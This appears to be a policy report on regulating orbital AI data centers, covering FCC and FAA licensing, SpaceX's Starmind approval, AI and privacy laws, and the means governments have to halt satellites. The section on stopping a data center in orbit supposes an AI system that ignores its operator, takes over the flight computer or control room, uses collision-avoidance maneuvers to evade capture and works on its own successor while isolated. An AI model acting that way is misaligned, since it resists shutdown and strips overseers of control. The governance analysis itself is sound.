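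Ground stations in the United States would need FCC approval, so the firm would use foreign ones. It might also send its traffic by laser to an American communications constellation, which would relay the data to the ground. In a licensing order of July 2026, the FCC opened a further inquiry into links between American-licensed and foreign-licensed satellites, so it may ban such links or put conditions on them.

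The remaining option is to target the customers. If they are in the United States, the government could forbid them to buy and order banks not to process their payments, much as Britain barred advertisers from pirate radio. If they are abroad, the US government would need help from their governments or have to threaten sanctions. If the firm uses the computing itself, this option gives the government no leverage.

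The United States therefore has its best chances to intervene before launch, by controlling the chips and the rocket. Congress could also borrow from its law on satellites that photograph the Earth, which applies to anyone under American "jurisdiction or control". Von der Dunk reports that officials have read "control" to include the use of American rockets or ground stations, or substantial sales of data in the United States. A similar law for orbital computing would cover a foreign company that relied on any of these, but not one that did without them all. Today, such a company would most likely depend on China.

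The firm could also rent a building in its new host country, probably for less. A satellite is attractive only if the firm expects the host to change its mind, because the host could seize a building. But the firm would then be relying on the satellite being physically out of reach, and the choice of flag would hardly matter.

### Market access as port state control

Satellites never enter a port, but most commercial ones need customers in large countries. A state that controls access to customers in its territory can set conditions for foreign satellites, as port inspectors do for foreign ships.

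The FCC explains the American system in *Space Bureau and Office of International Affairs Seek Comment on Satellite Market* (2026), a notice from March. Since 1997 it has presumed that satellites licensed by any WTO member should be allowed into the American market, as long as they provide services the United States has opened to competition under a WTO agreement. Other applicants must show that American satellites can compete fairly in their home market. The commission can also weigh national security, law enforcement and foreign policy, attach conditions, and in exceptional cases refuse access. About a quarter of the more than 200 satellite systems it has approved have foreign licenses. Gibraltar has licensed more of these than Japan, and Papua New Guinea more than Spain.

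Critics think the system is too lenient with these operators. ICLE (2026), a law and economics research center, describes "minimal regulatory friction" for satellites from WTO members. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, complained in January that "foreign" operators (its quotation marks) can serve Americans without going through full licensing. Papua New Guinea, Rwanda and Tonga all belong to the WTO, so an unlikely flag is not in itself an obstacle to serving Americans.

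But the FCC does hold foreign satellites to some American standards. The debris rules it adopted in 2020 apply to foreign satellites seeking market access as well as to American ones (Federal Register, 2020). SpaceX asked the FCC to reconsider or clarify how the rules treat foreign systems, according to a 2024 FCC order. Debris has little to do with radio, so the rules are a precedent for using market access to enforce other policies. If Congress gave it the authority, the FCC could in principle require foreign data centers to disclose which models they run.

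Enforcing such a condition would be harder than inspecting a ship, because a port inspector can go into the engine room, while the FCC would have to rely on documents the operator submitted. A larger gap is that market access is only permission for a foreign satellite to communicate with ground stations in the United States, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *FCC Seeks Comment on Satellite Market Access Reciprocity* (2026). A satellite internet company needs this permission because every customer's dish is a ground station. But an orbital data center could send its results to a station in Norway or Chile, and they would reach Chicago through undersea cables like data from any other foreign website, so American customers might not notice if the FCC refused market access.

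The commission is due to vote in December 2026 on a proposal to tighten the rules. According to *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (Neenan, 2026), the proposal would restrict foreign satellite companies if their home countries restrict American ones. The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, says the proposal "seeks comment" on the idea, so a vote in favor would start a consultation and change no rules yet. *FCC Considers Reciprocal Restrictions on Foreign Satellite Operators Amid US-Europe Tensions* (Faleti, 2026) connects the proposal with the dispute between the United States and Europe over spectrum and licensing.

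*Comments to the FCC Regarding Satellite Market Access Reciprocity* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, proposes a broader test, under which the operator of every foreign-licensed system would have to show that American satellites can compete in the system's home market. American and foreign satellite companies have urged the commission to be slow to change its policy. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Should be Slow to Block U.S. Market Access, Satellite Companies Say* (2026) quotes their argument that satellite services are "inherently international".

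The FCC's proposal would rank flags by reciprocity, meaning how they treat American companies, which is the wrong test for dangerous computing. It would penalize countries that regulate American satellites strictly, such as members of the European Union, and a haven that welcomed everyone and regulated nobody would pass easily. Port state control works because it ranks flags by how safe their ships are.

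Two draft European Union laws come closer to the maritime model. The proposed Space Act would set safety and environmental requirements for foreign operators that serve European customers, with exemptions for those whose home rules the EU judges equivalent. The US government expressed "deep concern" to the EU about the burden on American companies. The Digital Networks Act covers satellites that rely on a frequency filing by a non-EU country. According to the FCC's notice, the operator would have to show that this country has "tools for immediate accountability in case of unlawful use". This is a genuine-link requirement with a penalty, because a satellite with a nominal flag could lose the right to use European spectrum. Neither draft deals with AI models, and an orbital data center could also avoid this penalty by sending its data to ground stations outside Europe.

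### A flag for data

The "digital flag state" proposal would work in the opposite direction by limiting how far other countries' laws apply to a satellite. Joseph Yaffe, who proposed it in Bloomberg Law, is an executive of Aetherflux, which plans to put data centers in orbit. He imagines an American bank sending its fraud detection model to a satellite that passes over a country under American sanctions twenty minutes later. A cautious compliance officer might wonder whether the bank has exported the model there. To remove the doubt, Yaffe would treat an American-licensed satellite as American soil for privacy and export rules. In return, the operator would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

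The proposal could close one gap in the law for satellites flying the American flag. If such a satellite counted as American soil, an American rule that covered only computers on American territory might apply to it, provided lawmakers extended the principle beyond privacy and exports.

Yaffe may overstate the problem this rule addresses, though. Under American export regulations, launching a spacecraft does not count as an export, and neither, with some exceptions, does sending data with end-to-end encryption. European privacy law applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the computers are, so a satellite's position over the Atlantic does not change whether the law applies. Under Yaffe's rule, only the flag state's law would apply in orbit, so Europeans would lose some of that protection whenever their data went there.

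The comparison with ships is also incomplete. Von der Dunk describes a flag state's power over a ship as only "quasi-territorial", and in port the local law usually overrides it. Yaffe compares ground stations to customs gates, but officials there would see encrypted data going up and coming down and could not tell what the satellite had done in between. The tamper check would not help, because an intact chip can still run a prohibited model.

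The proposal does not require a genuine link between the operator and the flag state. If the United States adopted the rule for its own satellites, it would have a hard time refusing the same treatment to satellites from Rwanda or Tonga. Foreign governments would then have agreed in advance to let the flag state regulate the computing, even if the operator had chosen that state because it had no rules. Open registries never gave shipowners this much freedom from regulation, because their ships still had to come into port.

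## What orbital data center licenses examine, and which AI laws still apply

A company does not need to register its satellites in a lenient country if its own government never asks what they compute. SpaceX's Starmind is the best test of whether the American government asks, because it is the only orbital data center constellation the FCC has approved. The review took ten months, and rivals, astronomers and NASA all filed comments.

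### The application and the objections

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to operate up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX called them the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use all the energy of its star. The satellites would send nearly all their data by laser, to one another and to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which would relay it to the ground. SpaceX wanted radio frequencies only as a backup, for tracking and commanding satellites whose lasers had failed.

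The FCC licenses radio but not lasers, so its authority over these satellites rests largely on a backup radio link that SpaceX hopes to use rarely. A future operator without such a backup might not need an FCC license for its satellites, although it would probably still rely on licensed relay satellites or ground stations.

The main objections appear in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed in March. Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, warned of a "wall of satellites" that would get in the way of other companies' rockets, but doubted that SpaceX would ever build the system. The satellite company Viasat and an association of wireless internet providers feared radio interference. NASA wanted details of the orbits and launch schedule, and pointed out that the satellites' lasers could disturb sensitive instruments on its spacecraft.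 Astronomers objected to the satellites' brightness and to their waste heat, which infrared telescopes would detect. Other commenters worried about pollution from burning satellites and the effect of a brighter night sky on sleep and wildlife.

SpaceX replied that its constellation would occupy 0.005% of the volume between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers. It promised to try to make the satellites barely visible to the naked eye in the darkest skies, and to start with far fewer than the maximum so that scientists could measure the effects on the atmosphere.

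None of the objections that SpaceX answered concerned what the satellites would compute. In its reply, SpaceX promises computing power for "billions of users" but doesn't discuss which AI models would run in orbit, who could rent the chips or how officials could check. This is unsurprising, because the rivals cared about spectrum and orbits, and an objection can succeed at the FCC only if it raises something the commission has the power to decide.

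### SpaceX's argument that orbit is outside American territory

SpaceX's reply included an argument that could matter for AI law. Several commenters wanted a study under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their major decisions. It excludes decisions whose effects fall entirely outside American jurisdiction. SpaceX argued that operating satellites, and even bringing them down, is "inarguably extraterritorial", and supported this by quoting the Outer Space Treaty's ban on claiming territory in space.

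That reasoning does not necessarily extend to every American statute, so Congress may still be able to regulate orbital computing. SpaceX relied on the ban on territorial claims in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty but did not mention Article VIII, under which the United States keeps jurisdiction over the satellites on its register. NEPA also expressly excludes extraterritorial effects, which an AI law need not do. And a model's answers reach people on the ground, so it would be hard to argue that all the effects of running it were in space.

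The argument does point to a risk in how lawmakers word statutes. American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise. A law regulating "data centers in the United States" might therefore not cover Starmind, but one naming American satellites would.

SpaceX also argued, as a fallback, that earlier rulings had let the FCC license its satellites without an environmental assessment. A federal appeals court upheld one of those rulings in 2024. On September 30, the commission voted for a general rule exempting satellite licensing from NEPA reviews, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). Jewett (2026), in *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*, presents the vote as part of a broader effort to deregulate.

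### What the FCC approved

The FCC's Space Bureau approved Starmind on November 25 in order DA 26-1273, but did not give SpaceX everything it wanted. The bureau also denied petitions from Viasat, the American Astronomical Society and Amazon's satellite subsidiary.

| Subject | What SpaceX asked for | What the FCC decided |
|---|---|---|
| Number of satellites | Up to one million | Up to one million |
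| Altitude | 500 to 2,000 km | Six bands between 500 and 1,002 km, four of which need further approval |
| Radio from satellite to ground | 18.3–19.3 GHz | 18.8–19.3 GHz, for backup and emergencies only |
| Radio from ground to satellite | 28.6–29.1 GHz | 28.6–29.1 GHz, with the same limit |
| Deployment deadlines | None | One satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the rest by 2040 |
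| Bond that SpaceX would forfeit if it failed to build | None | None |
| Disposal of some satellites in high orbits or around the Sun | Permission | Decision deferred |

Under the license's radio conditions, SpaceX must coordinate with other satellite operators on these frequencies, cannot claim protection from their interference, and must immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harm, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. The license lasts 15 years, starting when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works.

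The FCC normally requires satellites in these orbits to reenter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that the commission accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two bands below 600 kilometers. For the four higher bands, SpaceX must submit a final plan and get its license modified before deploying any satellites there. The layout SpaceX gave the commission in March put 998,240 satellites, almost the whole constellation, in those four bands.

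If SpaceX kept to that layout, it could put only about 1,760 satellites in the lower bands, but at 120 kilowatts each they would have 211 megawatts of computing, as much as a very large data center on the ground. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet at most, partly because of limits on launches and cooling. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the application, but the forecast is plausible. Even a pilot fleet would be more than enough to run a prohibited model.

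The commission treated effects on the environment and astronomy as outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. It also declined to judge whether orbital data centers make commercial sense, Canales writes. It nevertheless concluded that Starmind "serves the public interest", according to ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026).

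No published account of the order mentions a condition on what the satellites compute. SpaceX must report twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach, but these figures give officials no information about the AI models the satellites run.

The Federal Communications Commission could in theory ask about dangerous computing when it licenses satellites. The Communications Act allows it to grant a license only if this serves the public interest, which is broad enough to include keeping such computing out of orbit. But the commission considers satellites' visible effect on the night sky to be outside its responsibility, so it would struggle to justify regulating their software. It has also made the public interest test more mechanical. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a licensing reform in July set "bright-line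 criteria" for meeting the test and reserved closer review for exceptional circumstances. The same reform also requires operators to share data on their satellites' positions, so the commission is willing to impose new requirements when they concern collisions.

### The American gap in mission authorization

The FAA comes closer to asking about computing than the FCC does. Before a launch, the rocket company must tell the FAA what the payload does, who owns it, how it is intended to operate over its lifetime and any plans to encrypt its data. The FAA shares this information with other departments, including Defense and State, and can refuse a payload on safety, security or foreign policy grounds.

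An official who already suspected a satellite of banned computing could use this review to stop it. But an honest description of a data center satellite might say only that it runs AI models for customers, whether it sorts photographs or helps design a pathogen. The review also happens only once, before launch, and the operator can upload a new model the next day. The FAA has no authority over what a satellite does in orbit.

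The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth. It considers what a satellite will be able to photograph, and can restrict especially sensitive imagery. A data center satellite that doesn't photograph the Earth doesn't need this license. Still, NOAA's system shows that American law can regulate the information a satellite produces as well as its hardware. Congress created the system because it thought some images could harm national security, and it could make a similar judgment about some AI models.

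President Trump tried to address the gap in an executive order of August 13, 2025, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry*. It gave the Commerce Department 150 days to propose a process for authorizing missions that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty covers but existing rules do not clearly govern. The order mainly aimed to speed up authorization. Companies planning unusual missions, such as repairing satellites or mining asteroids, had complained for years that they didn't know whose permission to seek.

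The order has done little so far to bring orbital computing under review. A president cannot give an agency a licensing power that Congress has not granted, so Commerce would need a new statute to punish a company that went ahead without its approval. Officials could also decide that there is no regulatory gap to fill, since an orbital data center already has an FCC license and a payload review. SpaceX obtained its Starmind license 15 months after the order, apparently without separate authorization of the mission.

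The order has had more influence on launches. It directed the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews for launch and reentry licenses, and directed agencies to look for state coastal rules that hinder spaceports. Local opponents of a ground-based data center can use such reviews and rules to delay it. If computing moves to orbit, opponents will have to fight launch sites instead, and the order would leave them fewer ways to do so.

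### Licenses in Europe, Britain and Japan

The European Union has no general space licensing law yet. The European Commission's proposed Space Act, published in June 2025 and intended to apply from 2030, would require operators to meet common standards on collision avoidance, debris, light pollution, environmental footprint and cybersecurity. Large constellations would face extra requirements. The proposal would require more of operators than the FCC required of Starmind, particularly on astronomy and the environment, but it doesn't cover AI models either. Its cybersecurity rules would require operators to protect their computers from intruders, but wouldn't help if an operator itself chose to run something dangerous.

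British law gives officials more discretion. They can refuse an operator's license on grounds of national security, international obligations or the national interest, and a minister could use any of these grounds against a planned AI service that seemed to be a threat. But nothing requires officials to look for such a threat, and they might not do so for a small data center satellite with a respectable owner.

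Japan's Space Activities Act of 2016 has the most relevant test. An applicant must state the purpose of its satellite and how it will use it, and officials must be satisfied that these fit the principles of Japanese space policy and are unlikely to harm public safety. This works well for a satellite with one purpose. A data center's purposes depend on its customers and change after the license is granted, so officials would need a list of its models and customers and the right to an updated list.

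Japan could probably require such a list with a modest change to its regulations, but in the United States, Congress would first have to decide which agency should receive it.

### Laws that apply wherever the computer is

AI laws matter for orbital data centers as well as satellite licenses. Most of these laws do not depend on where a data center is, so moving one to orbit does not by itself avoid them. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes orbital data centers as a way to "sidestep the physical and regulatory limitations of terrestrial facilities", which is true of rules that depend on location.

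| What the rule depends on | Examples | Does it apply to chips in orbit? |
|---|---|---|
| Who developed the model | California's frontier AI law; bills before Congress | Yes |
| Where the customers or affected people are | EU AI Act; GDPR, the EU's privacy law | Yes, if the operator serves people in the EU or has an office there |
| The chip, or who uses it remotely | American export rule of November 2026 | Probably, but the definitions may not fit satellites |
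| Where the data center is | Zoning; power and water permits; moratoria | No, except at factories, launch sites and ground stations |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with biological weapons, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so a company could not avoid the law by keeping its most dangerous model in-house. None of these duties depends on where the chips are. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, would almost certainly have to comply for its own models on Starmind.

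But the law mainly requires disclosure, does not ban any model, and covers only developers. If a satellite company rented its chips to someone running another firm's freely downloadable model, neither would necessarily have any duties under it. The same gap exists for data centers on Earth. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws like this one in court.

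Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, they would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators would work alongside the staff who train and test the models, so they could do most of their job even if the models later ran in orbit.

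The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and companies outside the EU if people in the EU use what their systems produce. A French customer could therefore bring a model on Starmind under the Act, and the developer of a very capable model would have to assess and reduce the most serious risks it posed. Someone who ran a model in orbit for their own purposes and had no connection with Europe would be outside the Act, as they would be if they ran it in Texas.

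The GDPR similarly applies to a company's European offices even if the company processes the data elsewhere. This leaves little basis for LaRivee and Petit's suggestion that no legal framework governs how companies may use data in orbit. A company that trained a model in orbit on Europeans' personal information would need the same legal grounds as one that trained it in Dublin. Regulators might have more trouble discovering what the company had done, but they could still demand its records and fine it.

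Export law is less certain to apply in orbit. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on November 19 and requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is aimed at Chinese labs that rent chips abroad because they can't import them.

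A Chinese lab that rented chips on an American satellite would be doing much the same thing. But export controls usually apply when a chip leaves the country, and a launch does not count as an export, so a chip made in Texas and launched from Florida might reach orbit without being exported. The Commerce Department could close this gap by saying that its rule covers satellites, and pressure from Congress for stricter chip controls gives it a strong reason to. The rule would be harder to apply to a foreign company whose satellites used no American technology.

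### Zoning, permits and moratoria

A data center in orbit needs no zoning approval, grid connection or cooling water, so it avoids the controls that apply to these on the ground, as well as outright bans on new data centers. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of their energy use and resumed in 2022. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centers for a year after residents objected to a secretive project near the city's wells.

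Few of these measures concern what the computers do, but some politicians want to use them to regulate AI. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers, partly to give democratic institutions time to catch up with the technology. A moratorium would be crude, since it would stop a hospital's data center as well as a weapons developer's. But officials could enforce it without understanding the models, because building sites are easy to find.

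Local opposition has probably stopped more computing than any AI law has. Tsui and Martin counted 48 American projects that were blocked or stalled in 2025, when no state or federal law required approval for a model. A company that moved to orbit would therefore escape the controls that have hindered the industry most, while most of the rules it still had to follow would require documents. This supports Leicht's view that governments would lose practical leverage, even though the law on AI models would hardly change.

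Some site rules would still affect the company, because it would need factories, launch pads and ground stations, and would probably train its largest models on the ground for at least this decade. National governments, but not towns, could also extend a moratorium to launches of computing satellites.

### Where data in orbit is located

Some laws depend on where data is located, and no treaty settles where data aboard a satellite is legally located. Legislators can settle such questions by statute, as Congress did for inventions aboard American satellites, but they have not done so for data.

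In the meantime, providers may be able to withhold data stored abroad. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not reach data stored abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, more than four years after the warrant. It requires American providers to produce data they control whether it is inside or outside the United States. That wording covers data on a satellite, so the United States has already settled the question for its own investigators.

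Under an EU law on the resilience of financial firms, a bank's contract with a computing provider must name the regions or countries where the provider will process and store data. For important functions, the bank and its supervisors must also have the right to inspect the provider. A data center orbiting at 600 kilometers circles the Earth about 15 times a day, so a list of the countries beneath it would be useless. The bank could name the state of registry instead, but it can't be sure that its supervisor would accept this. Nobody could inspect the hardware while it is in orbit.

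The GDPR raises a similar problem because it restricts transfers of personal data to "third countries", and orbit isn't a country. Guidance from European privacy regulators treats data as transferred when one organization makes it available to another in a third country, which suggests that the recipient's location matters more than the server's. A French hospital that sent records to Starmind would then be transferring them to SpaceX in the United States. If it used a French company's satellites, there might be no transfer, even while the satellites were passing over Russia.

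Other laws require data to stay in a particular place. Russia requires companies to keep Russians' personal data in databases in Russia, and India's central bank requires payment companies to store their data in India. A satellite would probably not satisfy either rule, even if it were registered in Russia or India. For such data, companies have fewer options in orbit than on the ground.

The American export exception for encrypted data covers only sending and storing the data. A satellite generally has to decrypt data before processing it, so a manufacturer that wanted to process controlled weapons designs in orbit could not safely rely on the exception. The manufacturer would have to work out whether it had exported the designs and, if so, to which country.

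The "digital flag state" proposal would settle most of these questions by applying the law of the country where the satellite is registered. Until governments agree, the uncertainty will mainly discourage banks, hospitals and other careful customers, which already have regulators on the ground. It will matter much less to a company that runs its own models on its own satellites and has no customers asking where their data is.

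## Whether a government could stop a data center already in orbit

A company that runs its own models on its own satellites could break the law for some time before anyone noticed. If the American government did notice and decided that the satellites must stop running a model immediately, the difficulty of stopping it would depend on who or what resisted. The firm might be cooperative and want to obey, or defiant and refuse to stop a model that it could stop. It might also want to stop the model but find that the AI system on its satellites no longer obeys it.

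The table lists the government's options, from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Means | Who can use it | How soon it could work | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the firm | The home government, and others where the firm has assets or customers | Minutes to days | A firm that refuses or has lost control |
| Revoking the radio license | The state that issued it | Weeks to months | Laser links, and chips that keep running |
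| Closing ground stations | Each state that hosts one | Hours to days | Stations in other countries, and chips that need no contact |
| Refusing further launches | States that control suitable rockets | Years | Hardware already in orbit |
| Approaching with another spacecraft | A few space powers, mainly the United States, China and Russia | Weeks for one satellite | Satellites that move away, and large numbers of them |
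| Destroying the satellite | States with anti-satellite weapons | Minutes, after preparation | Large numbers, and the attacker's own fear of debris |

### Orders and licenses

If the firm cooperates, the government only has to order it to shut the data center down. Its engineers send a command, and the chips stop within minutes on every satellite they can contact. The main risk is a fault that stops a satellite from responding. In April 2010 the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to its operator, Intelsat, but kept transmitting. It drifted past other satellites for more than eight months, until its batteries ran down and its computer restarted.

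An order can also make a reluctant firm comply, as it did with Starlink in Brazil, but some executives may think what they are doing is worth the punishment.

An AI system that ignores its operator will also ignore a court, but the operator may still be able to cut its power. Satellites usually have a flight computer that steers the craft and manages its power, and separate computers that do the work customers pay for. If the AI runs only on the separate computers, engineers can command the flight computer to turn them off. This would not work if the AI had taken over the flight computer or the control room, which would be easier if the firm already used AI agents to manage its satellites.

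Revoking the firm's radio license would add little. It would make the firm's radio transmissions illegal, but it would not turn off any chips or affect Starmind's laser links. American law also normally gives the license holder at least 30 days to respond first, though the FCC can shorten this when life or property is at risk. Officials might hesitate, too, to take away the radio link that engineers use to steer satellites away from collisions. Threatening to revoke the license is more useful, because a firm that hopes to launch more satellites has a lot to lose.

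### Cutting the satellites off

Closing ground stations can be much faster. In a national emergency, the US Communications Act lets the president close radio stations and remove their equipment. Officers could reach an American antenna site within hours. Other governments could close the stations on their own territory.

A government without access to the stations could try jamming the signal with radio noise. Forethought describes two such campaigns against Starlink. In 2022, SpaceX largely defeated Russian jammers in Ukraine with software that switched frequencies. In 2026, Iran combined jamming with false GPS signals, and Starlink lost more than 80% of its data packets. SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10% in some areas but did not fully restore the service. Jamming can work, but only in the area it covers, and it does not affect lasers between satellites.

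Starmind would be especially hard to isolate because it relays its data through Starlink. Without SpaceX's help, governments might have to shut down much of Starlink to cut it off, including service that armed forces depend on.

Cutting a data center's link to the ground stops some harms better than others. A model that helps customers design a pathogen becomes harmless once its answers cannot reach them. A model that is working on its own successor could continue without any contact, which is why Leicht considers ground stations weak leverage in an emergency. Still, an isolated AI system cannot do much on Earth until it regains a link. Isolation could give governments more time to respond, provided that every country with a usable ground station took part.

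### Refusing further launches

A government that cannot stop a data center's existing satellites can still prevent the firm that owns them from replacing them. The FAA could immediately refuse to approve an American firm's next payload, but the satellites already in orbit would keep working until they wore out.

Forethought's cost model can be used to estimate how long that would take. It assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year and that satellites last five years. Suppose the firm has been replacing its satellites at a steady rate, so that their ages are evenly spread between zero and five years. A satellite of age *a* has 0.91ᵃ of its original computing power left. After a ban has lasted *t* years, the youngest satellite is *t* years old and the firm has retired every satellite older than five. Adding up the computing power at the remaining ages and dividing by the total before the ban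 gives the share that is left:

(0.91ᵗ − 0.91⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.91⁵)

After one year this is (0.910 − 0.624) ÷ (1 − 0.624), or 76%. If the firm keeps its satellites running past five years, only chip failures reduce the total, and the share left after t years is 0.91ᵗ.

| Years since the ban | Computing left if satellites retire at five years | Computing left if the firm keeps them running |
|---|---|---|
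| 1 | 76% | 91% |
| 2 | 54% | 83% |
| 3 | 34% | 75% |
| 4 | 16% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 62% |

A defiant firm's satellites would probably follow something closer to the slower decline. Forethought expects operators to retire satellites after five years mainly because newer chips will be so much better, but a firm under a launch ban could not send up newer chips. Its old satellites would also have enough electricity to keep running. Forethought assumes that solar panels lose 8% of their output each year but start out 52% larger than necessary. After ten years, they would still supply 66% of the power the satellite was designed for, while only 39% of the chips would still work. The thrusters might fail sooner, since Starlink's are rated for five years.

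A fast-growing constellation would also shrink more slowly than the middle column suggests, because most of its satellites would be new.

A launch ban would therefore work slowly. The firm would lose half its computing power in a little over two years if it retired satellites on schedule, and in more than seven if it did not. SpaceX could build a 211-megawatt fleet in Starmind's two lowest altitude bands. Even with the faster decline, a fleet that size would have about 35 megawatts after four years, far more than it takes to run one prohibited model. A ban could keep a small constellation from becoming a large one, but it would not help in an emergency.

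### Sending another spacecraft

A government could try to disable a satellite without destroying it by sending a second spacecraft to turn its solar panels away from the Sun. The second spacecraft might instead tow the satellite down into the atmosphere.

China has shown that it can dock with a satellite and tow it to another orbit. According to SpaceNews, its Shijian-21 spacecraft approached a dead Chinese navigation satellite, Beidou-2 G2, in late December 2021 and later docked with it. On January 22, 2022, Shijian-21 towed the satellite to an orbit 3,000 kilometers above the geostationary belt, the ring of satellites about 36,000 kilometers up. It released the satellite four days later and returned to the belt. China describes Shijian-21 as a debris-removal satellite. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation said that observers could see the mission as responsible cleanup or as a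 step toward a weapon.

China's abilities have improved since. In *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a recorded event from the Washington think tank CSIS, Samson said that Shijian-21 and a newer craft, Shijian-25, appeared to have practiced refueling repeatedly in the second half of 2025. A spacecraft that can refuel could visit more targets. Another speaker described five Chinese satellites moving together in low orbit, two of them within meters of each other. Low orbit is closer to where data centers would fly.

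But a working satellite can move out of the way, unlike Beidou-2 G2, which had been drifting for more than a decade. SpaceNews reports that when an American satellite approached two Chinese satellites in January 2022, both Chinese satellites moved away within two days, although the American one came no closer than about 73 kilometers. Starlink satellites already make 35 to 40 automatic maneuvers a year to avoid collisions. A cooperative firm could turn off automatic avoidance, but a defiant firm or an uncontrolled AI could use it to evade capture until the propellant ran out.

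Some satellites may also have guards. Japan, France, India and Germany are planning or building "bodyguard" satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward 'Bodyguard' Satellites*. *Polish startup Ares Shield hired to protect data center satellites* reports that the company will do this work with high-power microwave weapons. A private operator with such weapons could resist its own government as well as foreign attackers.

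Shijian-21 took about a month to deal with one satellite. At that pace, a single spacecraft would need almost 150 years to deal with the 1,760 satellites in Starmind's lowest bands. It could work faster in low orbit, especially if it started in the same orbital plane as its targets. Clayton Swope of CSIS points out that a spacecraft already in the same plane needs little fuel to reach another satellite.

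Forethought thinks the defender has the advantage, because an attacker must maneuver separately to reach each satellite, while the defender can launch replacements in batches. That is true in a conflict between countries, but a government that also controls the firm's launches could block the replacements. Such a government might remove one dangerous satellite in a few weeks and wear down a small constellation over several years.

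### Destroying the satellites

Four countries have carried out destructive anti-satellite tests: the United States, Russia, China and India. The first three have the most significant arsenals, which range from jammers to missiles and directed-energy weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026).

A missile can reach low orbit in minutes, but preparing the attack takes longer. In February 2008 the US Navy shot down a failing American spy satellite after several weeks of work on the missile and its software. The government was willing to destroy its own satellite, but this was a single target already about to fall out of orbit.

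Destroying a satellite higher up leaves dangerous debris. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 cataloged pieces from anti-satellite tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. Most of those come from one Chinese test in 2007, at an altitude of about 850 kilometers, where the air is too thin to bring fragments down quickly. SpaceX's proposed layout put nearly all of Starmind between 600 and 1,002 kilometers, and its satellites would be much larger than the one China destroyed. Enough debris could start Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which collisions produce fragments that cause more collisions, until some orbits become unusable.

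Forethought also estimates that an anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions of dollars, while a replacement satellite costs a few million. At $10 million each, missiles for 1,760 satellites would cost $17.6 billion even if none missed. No country has shown that it could fire that many.

Microwave weapons and lasers could disable satellites without breaking them apart. China is pursuing microwave and other directed-energy weapons, according to an American intelligence assessment that Forethought cites. France and Germany have expressed interest in lasers. A disabled satellite would still be a collision risk because it could no longer steer. A nuclear explosion could disable many satellites at once, but it would damage every country's satellites and violate the Outer Space Treaty. The Secure World Foundation finds that countries at war have so far used only non-destructive means against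 satellites.

An attack on a data center satellite would kill nobody aboard, so a government might be more willing to use force against it than against a building. Force is most plausible against a few satellites in very low orbits. Attacking a large constellation would be slow and expensive, and the debris could stay in orbit for decades after the emergency ended.

### Safe from thieves and inspectors

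The distance that makes a satellite hard to stop also makes it a good place to protect a valuable model from theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The research organization RAND has listed the ways attackers could steal weights, and Forethought notes that dishonest employees and physical access are among the hardest to prevent. No existing facility meets RAND's highest security standard, which is meant to withstand the most capable governments. A task force estimated that meeting it would take at least five years and substantial government help.

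A satellite has no staff and gets no maintenance visits. Engineers could build it without docking ports, data sockets or removable storage, so a spacecraft that reached it probably could not copy anything. The remaining weak points are on the ground. Someone could tamper with the chips before launch or break into mission control, and a model trained on Earth would usually leave a copy there. Forethought suggests that operators could instead train models in orbit and never send the weights to Earth.

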